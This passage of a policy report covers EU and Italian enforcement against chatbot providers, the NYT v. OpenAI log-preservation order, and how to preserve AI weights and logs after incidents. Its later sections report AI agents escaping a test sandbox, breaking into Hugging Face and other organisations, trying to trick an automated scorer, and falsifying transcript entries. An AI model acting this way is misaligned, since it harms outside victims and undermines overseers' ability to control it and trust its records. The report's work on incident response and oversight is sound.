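The investigation continued for another year and a half. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described this as the first GDPR fine on generative AI. The grounds included the failed information campaign and OpenAI's failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

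OpenAI challenged the fine in a Rome court, which suspended it in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with its only EU base in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then, but the court ruled that a pending case must move to the new lead authority.

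The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules. The ruling also did not annul the 2023 emergency order, which was not the subject of the lawsuit. The court noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures can last at most three months. In an emergency, the Garante could therefore probably block a chatbot from a company based in Ireland, but it would usually have to leave the final decision to the Irish regulator.

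### The order against DeepSeek

On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed their app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that, when the authority checked, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked for people who had already registered. New users could have difficulty signing up, though DeepSeek attributed this to cyberattacks on its website. The authority concluded that the companies behind DeepSeek were offering a service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. The full board ordered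 them to immediately stop processing those people's data.

The DeepSeek order was in some ways stricter than the one against ChatGPT. It imposed a "definitive" limit instead of a temporary one, although the investigation had only just begun, and it set no conditions for lifting the limit. It did not require the companies to report on their compliance, perhaps because they had already denied that the Garante had any authority over them.

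The order seems to have had little effect. The companies had withdrawn the app before the Garante acted, and the website was still open on the day of the order. Repeating its check of the website would show the authority whether it had closed to Italians, but not whether DeepSeek had stopped using the Italian data already stored in China. DeepSeek also publishes model weights, which anyone in Italy could run without the company. Running them on a personal computer would avoid one of the Garante's main objections, because the user's conversations would not be sent to China.

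OpenAI cooperated because it wanted its Italian customers back and was setting up a European subsidiary. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had no plans for Italy, and it had not appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires. So the same legal power had much less practical force against DeepSeek.

### The Commission's powers over AI models

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It imposes extra duties on the most capable ones, which it classes as posing a "systemic risk". The Commission enforces these rules itself, through its AI Office, so a dispute like the one between Italy and Ireland should not arise. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) outlines the Commission's main powers.

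| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it, and demand access | The documents are not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a company comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
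| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company must have acted intentionally or negligently |

Access under Article 92 can include the source code as well as the connection customers use. Withdrawing a product normally means no longer supplying it, while a recall also takes it back from people who already have it. Recalling a hosted model would mean cutting off existing customers, but a recall could not retrieve downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

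Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a company for refusing one, denying access to a model or giving misleading answers. A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum daily penalty under the AI Kill Switch Act.

Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments in 2026, kept that date. It did delay the separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese news service Yicai.

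### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen says they went to more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that were not already talking to the office informally.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in mid-October, about ten weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, they concerned an OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

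The Commission seems to have gone no further than Article 91. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10, apparently without the Commission having to demand access. The next day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

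Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). One difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, while the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Even a valid order might not have stopped the attack. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model's availability in the EU, but a company can run an agent on its own American servers even if the model is unavailable there.

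### Could the Commission act in an emergency?

The Act has no dedicated emergency procedure and no fixed timetable for ordinary cases. A cautious Commission would request information first, then test the model and start a "structured dialogue" with the company. During the dialogue, the company can offer safety measures, which the Commission can then make binding.

The company also has the right to comment before an authority takes a measure against it. This right, in Article 94 of the AI Act, comes from the EU's general product safety rules, which give a company at least ten working days to comment. If the AI Office allowed two weeks for documents, four weeks for testing and the minimum time for comment, a restriction would take about eight weeks, even without a dialogue.

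The Commission could probably go much faster. It does not have to hold a dialogue. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but oddly does not expressly require one before it demands a withdrawal. The borrowed product safety rules also let an authority skip the ten days if the matter is too urgent to wait, as long as it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews the measure.

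Together these provisions could support something close to an emergency order, with the hearing held after the restriction takes effect. But nobody has tested this reading, and a company would argue that the Commission first needed evidence from an evaluation. The company could challenge the measure in the EU's General Court, but it would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

Little in the Act would help to confirm a shutdown. The Commission could request a company's records under Article 91 and fine it for a false answer, but Article 93 does not require a confirmation or an inspection. Regnier would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, which an inspector would need to know before checking a withdrawal.

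### Incident reports and records

A fast procedure is useful only if the Commission knows that something has happened. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no number of days for these reports, but the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 does:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
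- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Each deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident and its model's possible involvement. Three of these deadlines are shorter than the single 15-day limit in the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Companies that haven't signed can show in another way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

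Under the code, companies should also keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, longer than Anthropic's usual 30 days for prompts and outputs. That information need not include the weights or every log. The EU's separate orders to preserve electronic evidence are for criminal investigations, not the AI Office's supervision.

Incident reporting worked poorly in 2026. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a corporate blog post. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but its leaders had reportedly known for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident, and Regnier would not say when the report arrived. In May, OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.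 The Commission told Euractiv that the company was in contact with the AI Office about the attack but had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

The law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If an agent breaks into a server and is caught before doing damage, the company might not have to report it, even though the incident could be the Commission's best warning of a larger attack. A duty to report unauthorised access, whatever the damage, would cover such cases.

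### Whether to hear the company first

The slower procedure protects against acting on a mistake. A company that sees the Commission's reasons can correct a factual error before millions of people lose a service, and testing gives both sides evidence to argue from instead of an unpublished suspicion. Two weeks of testing before the US order of June 2026 might have settled much of the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak.

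Italy's ChatGPT case also supports hearing the company first. The privacy notice had been missing for four months, and OpenAI offered to meet within days of the order. Giving OpenAI ten working days to reply would have added little harm and might have spared Italians a month without the service. But OpenAI made its changes quickly because it was losing access to a national market. The ordinary investigation took 19 months from the first order to the fine, and a court then annulled the result. This shows how long a company may wait before facing any consequence, but not that careful procedures are useless, because the annulment was about which country had authority.

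The case for waiting is much weaker when an agent is attacking someone. The Hugging Face attack would have ended long before a ten-day comment period did. The AI Office also has few staff available to speed up its evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A company that answers slowly or offers one inadequate fix after another could keep them busy for months.

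The Commission could follow the full procedure when a model might pose a danger and skip the prior hearing only when the model is already causing serious harm. It should publish those criteria before it needs them. An urgent restriction could also expire after three months, like a provisional measure under the GDPR, unless the Commission had tested the model and heard the company by then.

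## The court order to keep ChatGPT logs and other preservation duties

Neither of Italy's chatbot orders required a company to keep evidence. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright suits led by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted, a duty that lasted four and a half months. There was no emergency, but the court papers show in unusual detail what happens when an AI provider has to stop deleting its logs, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require after each order.

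### From a refusal to an order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. They say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles for people who have not paid for them. ChatGPT's output logs, which record users' prompts and the answers, could show how often that happens. But OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it, and it erases API logs automatically after 30 days.

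Each side accuses the other of delay. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) point out that The Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve users' requests and the models' outputs. OpenAI replied the next month that keeping everything indefinitely would be inappropriate and infeasible. In its objection to the court's order, OpenAI (2025) complained that The Times then waited ten months before protesting.

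In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate the deleted chats or make them anonymous. The publishers raised the matter again in May, and on May 13 she issued a two-page *Order* (Wang, 2025). OpenAI had to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang noted that the company still had not said whether it would set this data aside without a court order. According to OpenAI, she issued the order the day after the publishers sent a letter, before the company had a chance to answer it.

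The order took effect immediately and had no end date. Within two days OpenAI told the court it was taking what steps it could, so a provider can evidently start suspending routine deletion quickly. The company said that complying with the order's full wording would have taken months of engineering. Wang later limited the duty to what OpenAI had already saved, which was the text of prompts and outputs from the API and the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

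By then, the publishers' lawsuit had been running for more than 16 months, and most of what users had deleted in that time was gone. Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers claimed OpenAI destroyed roughly a third of all conversation data in the first month of the lawsuit. OpenAI denies deleting anything because of the lawsuit.

### What OpenAI kept and who could see it

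Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, published an explanation for users on June 5, more than three weeks after the order. The table is based on that explanation, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025).

| Service | Did the order apply? | OpenAI's usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | Erases deleted chats within 30 days |
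| API | Yes | Erases logs after 30 days |
| API with "zero data retention" | No | Never stores prompts or outputs |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Lets the customer decide how long to keep chats |

A preservation order cannot recover a log that the company never made. If someone misused a model through an account with zero data retention, investigators would have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the customer's own records.

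OpenAI stored the saved chats in a separate system. Only a small, audited team of its legal and security staff could open them, and only to meet legal obligations; the publishers did not receive them. These controls probably reduced the risk of misuse, but users had only OpenAI's description of them. At a hearing on May 27, Wang said the data would not become public and the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). A few users tried to join the case to object, but the court refused because they were not parties, as *Ars Technica* reported in *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users’ deleted chats*.

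### Whether the deleted chats were necessary

OpenAI argued that the publishers already had more than enough to study. It had kept tens of billions of conversations, too many to read, and both sides had long accepted that they would have to use a sample. OpenAI also said the publishers had produced no evidence that ordinary people use ChatGPT to read news articles for free. By the publishers' own estimate, it said, at least 99.994% of the chats they wanted saved would be irrelevant to their claims.

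The publishers replied that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are more likely than others to delete the conversation. Wang had described such a user at the January hearing. Three days after her first order, she wrote in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025) that OpenAI still had not dealt with the problem. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision on June 26. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

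The publishers' argument is statistically sound. Suppose users had deleted half of the infringing chats but only a tenth of the others. A sample of the remaining chats would show only about 56% of the true rate of infringement (0.5 ÷ 0.9), and a larger sample would not correct the error. But nobody had shown that users behaved this way, and a judge could use the same reasoning to order that everyone's deleted chats be kept in almost any lawsuit.

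In May Wang also ordered a more precise solution that OpenAI had proposed. The company would compare a sample of chats marked for deletion with a sample of those it was keeping. If the samples were alike, it would not need to save the rest of the chats marked for deletion. The results remain under seal, and the preservation order stayed in force for another four months.

The paywall argument did not apply to the API, because API customers cannot choose individual logs to delete. OpenAI raised this point and lost. A simpler reason to include the API was that OpenAI erased nearly all API logs after 30 days, so without an order there would have been almost nothing to sample.

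### Deletion requests and European law

The day after the order, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Wang asking her to reconsider, saying that the order would force it to disregard legal, contractual and regulatory commitments to hundreds of millions of people. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. But a European regulator might not accept that an American copyright case needed every chat that Europeans had deleted. OpenAI could have been fined in Europe for keeping those chats, but the US court could have sanctioned it for deleting them. On whether the order violated the GDPR, Lightcap said only that OpenAI had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet the company's privacy standards.

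The two sides agreed on narrower terms, which Wang approved on October 9 in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The general duty ended as of September 26. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were. Many of the domains are small news sites, which the publishers presumably suspect of using ChatGPT to copy articles.

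This list targeted preservation at accounts that someone had a reason to suspect. If the publishers had been able to draw it up in May, the court could have spared nearly all other users. The agreement also removed most of the conflict with European law, but by then OpenAI had been keeping Europeans' deleted chats for more than four months.

### The sample of 20 million conversations

OpenAI did not have to hand over the chats it had saved under the May order. The next dispute was about its ordinary logs of chats that users had not deleted. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI compresses old logs, so it had to retrieve and unpack each conversation in the sample and then remove details that could identify the user.

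In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to search it for relevant conversations and hand over only those. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' earlier estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample. It also described people asking ChatGPT about their immigration status or drafting intimate letters, and cited research on how often attempts to anonymise data fail.

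In a letter to Wang, News Plaintiffs (2025) said they had not conceded that the other conversations were irrelevant. They cited OpenAI research suggesting that 14–24% of users look up people, current events, products and recipes, the kind of material newspapers publish. A chat that copies no article could still help show whether people use ChatGPT instead of a newspaper. The publishers also argued that users were protected enough if identifying details were removed and a court order restricted who could see the logs.

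Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. He reasoned that people had voluntarily given their chats to OpenAI, so their privacy interest was weaker than in a secretly recorded phone call, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*. He also relied on the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the limits on access. His first reason would be much less persuasive for deleted chats, because users had told OpenAI to erase them.

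In December OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, which an AI tool had made to protect users. Wang estimated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the material "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

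### Did OpenAI obey?

The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting logs while the preservation order was in force. According to their July 2026 motion, the company had to replace more than a million of the conversations the publishers had chosen for the sample, about 5%, because it had allowed them to be deleted. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. If a user deleted one of the chosen conversations that summer, OpenAI should have moved it to the separate store. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about how and whether the company had complied.

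The news plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of concealing for two years that it could search its logs for their articles. They say it already had a collection of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. In August, OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that the company considers the disputed conduct routine for a lawsuit of this kind. Much of the testimony behind the publishers' allegations is still secret.

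Whoever is right, the missing logs came to light months after the order, and only because the publishers had asked for particular conversations. An agency could test whether a provider is complying with a preservation duty in the first week by having staff open a few accounts, delete some chats and ask the provider to produce them.

### Three other legal models

Judge Wang issued the order in one lawsuit, but governments also have standing rules for preserving electronic records. The table compares section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code; the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026; and the cybersecurity directions that India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued in April 2022.

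| | US preservation request | EU preservation order | India's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A request from a government agency, with no judge involved | An order in a criminal case, which a judge or prosecutor issues or approves | None; the duty always applies |
| Scope | Records the provider already has | Stored data about specified users | Logs of all the company's computer systems |
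| Duration | 90 days, renewable for another 90 | 60 days, plus 30 if needed, and longer once authorities request the data | The most recent 180 days at any time |
| Secrecy | The section does not forbid telling the user | The provider must keep the order confidential | The rule is public |
| Cost | The provider pays for storage; the government generally pays for retrieving data it obtains | The provider can recover costs only if the country pays for similar domestic orders | The company pays |

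The American request gives investigators time to get a warrant or court order. It is fast because an agency only has to ask, and the provider must comply. The provider keeps the records until the agency has further legal authority to see them. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court held that such requests were not an unlawful seizure of a user's data, partly because he could still use his account. But a user whose records are preserved can no longer erase them, which was the main complaint against Wang's order.

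An agency could probably use section 2703(f) to make a provider preserve chatbot logs, because the law covers companies that store or process data for the public. The section is less likely to cover a model's weights, since the surrounding law is about customers' communications and records. It also applies only to records that exist when the request arrives, so an agency that wanted next week's logs would need to ask again or get a different order.

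The EU regulation requires more justification but can also let authorities obtain data faster. They can order a provider to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves people's conversations probably qualifies, but an API that stores nothing may not.

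India's directions require companies to keep logs for 180 days, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Companies must report a cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it or hearing about it, and must provide the logs with the report or on request. The list of incidents includes attacks on AI systems. CERT-In's guidance mentions records such as firewall, server and application logs, which can show who connected to a system and when, but a company could keep all of these without storing what its users said to a chatbot.

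### Keeping everything or freezing it on request

A freeze affects people's privacy only when someone has a reason to request one, but it can't bring back records that have already expired. OpenAI told the Australian government about the June 2026 Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. If the only evidence had been in logs that were deleted after 30 days, a preservation order that September would have come too late. Under a 180-day rule, investigators would still have had more than three months to collect it. OpenAI had kept enough records to discover the breach itself, but a government can't count on a provider doing that.

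Keeping every conversation gives hackers more to steal. Even without a breach, people may stop asking a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem if they know they can't delete the answer. Stored data can also lead to new demands, as OpenAI found when Wang added 88 million logs to the first 20 million. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data.

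An AI law could treat operational records and conversations differently. Providers could always keep about six months of access logs, machine load and records of which model version ran where. These contain much less about users' private lives, though an access log still shows when someone used the service. Providers could delete conversations after 30 days unless they discovered an incident or received an order. They should then keep the conversations from the model, accounts and dates involved. Some misuse is visible only across many accounts, so this would sometimes still affect many people. In those cases, the provider could save a random sample of the remaining conversations.

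The freeze should also end on a fixed date unless a judge renews it. The agency may need to keep the freeze secret from a suspect, who might otherwise switch to another provider. Secrecy is much harder to justify if the freeze covers millions of people, because they would go on deleting conversations, believing that nobody was keeping them.

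## Preserving weights and telemetry after an AI incident

A provider can suspend its deletion schedule only once it knows an incident has occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its test until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended.

### The breach of Hugging Face

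OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could exploit software flaws. It ran many copies of them as agents, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents got out through a server that supplied them with software packages. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published later.

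| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing the package server; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After the server fails, OpenAI takes it offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Security tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
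| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own research systems leads it to start stopping the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the test with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had produced them. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

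Preserved files helped OpenAI and Hugging Face realise that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's responders had saved files from an account on an outside service where the agents stored data, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. If the responders had deleted the files to clean up, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

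Hugging Face eventually recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took from July 9 to July 13, according to its technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes at length. It reconstructed them from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base, and matched these with logs from its own platform. It obtained the agents' logs only while fighting off the intrusion. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report with the little that OpenAI had published by July 29.

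An order to OpenAI would not have protected either set of logs. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that receives an order has to preserve records, so an agency would need to send separate requests to the victim and to any outside service the model had used.

In other cases only the provider has useful records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the stored transcripts of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed. If Anthropic had deleted those transcripts, the incidents might never have been discovered.

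### How more evidence changed the explanation

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions to OpenAI's test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were instead mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack. For the investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the models write out before they act, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

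A model's written reasoning can also mislead investigators. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later reran the models from chosen points in the saved transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. One model, Mythos 5, behaved much the same when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. It could correct itself because it still had both the transcripts and the models.

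### The evidence to keep

| Evidence | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | Whether this version of the model tends to repeat the behaviour |
| System instructions | What the company told the model, and what it left out |
| Safety filters | Why a harmful request or action got through |
| Software version and settings | Whether a fault or recent change in the surrounding code contributed |
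| Tool permissions | What the model could reach, and with whose credentials |
| Transcripts | What the model received, wrote and did, in order |
| Access logs | Who used the model, when, and on which machines |
| State of agents still running | Which tasks were unfinished, and which files and programs the agents had created |

In Anthropic's incidents, the system instructions falsely stated that Claude had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for its target. An investigator could not have learned either fact from the weights.

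*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends a separate log for each component, including the filters and the code that connects the model to its tools. If a harmful message gets through, the model's log may not show whether the filter misjudged the message or never received it. The paper also recommends recording each tool's state, such as the contents of an online shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it.

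For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 experts from universities and companies about attacks on agents. The paper also proposes recording everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, because an attacker can plant false information there. Other proposed records cover who delegated each task, whose identity the agent used for each tool, and how much freedom the agent actually had, since an agent with permission to act alone may still have asked a person to approve the harmful step. These proposals are expert judgements, and the paper leaves open which records should be compulsory.

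Gaps in the records made METR's investigation harder. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them in the time available. METR had to estimate the times and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's working environment had reset, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. METR still believes it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

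A company cannot add most of these details after an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) therefore suggests that companies may need to capture relevant logs continuously, and warns that agents' existing memory systems may not keep enough of a record.

### Why saved weights may not repeat the behaviour

After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. Suppose a model attacked such systems in 50 of 100 runs under the test conditions. An investigator with the right weights but the commercial setup might see less than one attack per 100 runs and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

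Chance also affects the result. A model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs with the same prompt can diverge. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original stop may have been luck. Investigators therefore need to rerun a model many times. It helps to save the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, but small differences in how chips round their calculations can still change the output.

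An agent's behaviour can also depend on its surroundings. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, and some gave others tasks. A copy running alone would receive none of these messages. Websites and outside services also change, so investigators need the responses the agents received at the time. If those responses are saved, investigators can replay much of an incident on a disconnected machine without risking a second attack.

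### A preservation procedure

The company should begin when it discovers the incident, without waiting for an order, and put one person in charge.

1. Suspend automatic deletion. This covers logs, transcripts, temporary files and old versions of the model. If nobody yet knows which accounts or dates matter, the company can suspend deletion everywhere for a day or two and then narrow the freeze.
2. Capture short-lived state. Engineers save the memory of running machines, the list of active agents and their open connections. Much of what is in the AI chips' memory is replaceable, because anyone with the weights and a complete transcript can calculate it again. The files and programs that an agent has created on other machines may not be.
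3. Take a snapshot. Engineers copy the weights, instructions, filters, software, permissions and logs as they stood at one recorded time. They should copy from the machines that were running the model, because the company's main code store may already hold a newer version.
4. Hash every file. They record the hashes and immediately send a list of them to someone outside the team, such as the agency.
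5. Store a sealed copy. The company encrypts the files and keeps them on a system that its ordinary staff and its AI agents cannot reach. Investigators work from a second copy, so a mistake cannot damage the original.
6. Log custody. Each entry in the chain of custody states who handled which file, when, why and what the hash was afterwards. A second person signs it.

A hash is usually a string of 64 characters, however large the file, and no one knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. At a reading speed of two gigabytes a second, hashing two terabytes of weights would take about 17 minutes. The agency can hold the hash while the company keeps the weights, and months later anyone allowed to hash the sealed copy can check that it is the same file.

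A matching hash does not prove that the company saved the right file, since it could have sealed an older and better-behaved version. To make this harder, the company should record each version's hash when it first deploys that version, before anyone has a reason to substitute another. If the saved file's hash no longer matches, the custody log narrows down when the file changed and who had access to it.

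### When to stop the model first

A model that is attacking someone can do a lot of damage while engineers copy files. On July 19, OpenAI's alert came at 12:03, and its responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine outside their own environment. Responders should stop the model at once, even if they lose evidence, when it can alter the records or when serious harm is continuing and they have no other way to block it.

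Providers can often stop an attack without losing much evidence. Cutting the network connection leaves the machine's memory intact, as with CISA's infected firewalls. If an agent runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), engineers can usually pause the virtual machine and save its memory to disk. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code. They are meant to contain the agents, but would also make evidence easier to save.

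If only a power cut will work, the company should cut the power and write down what it probably lost. It will lose much less if its systems send each log entry to a separate store as soon as they create it.

An order could let a company disconnect compromised machines immediately but require it to copy them before wiping them, since repairs can usually wait a little longer. In July, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines that it knew the agents had compromised. This removed anything the agents had left behind, but the company does not say in its report whether it copied the machines first.

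### How much storage the evidence needs

We assume that a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each taking up two bytes. We also assume that it handles a billion requests a day, and that each prompt and its output together take up five kilobytes. For the last two rows of the table, we assume 200 bytes for each access log entry and 20 megabytes for each agent's transcript, enough for about five million tokens, or pieces of words.

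| What the company keeps | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| One day of prompts and outputs | 1 billion × 5 KB | 5 TB |
| 90 days of prompts and outputs | 5 TB × 90 | 450 TB |
| 90 days of access logs | 1 billion × 200 bytes × 90 | 18 TB |
| Transcripts of 1,300 agents | 1,300 × 20 MB | 0.026 TB |

The weights account for less than half a percent of the storage needed for the weights and 90 days of conversations. Ten versions of the model would need only 20 terabytes. The transcripts of an incident as large as the Hugging Face breach would fit on a memory stick, if the company knew which ones to keep. The conversations would take up much more space with images and video, though compression would reduce the size of the text.

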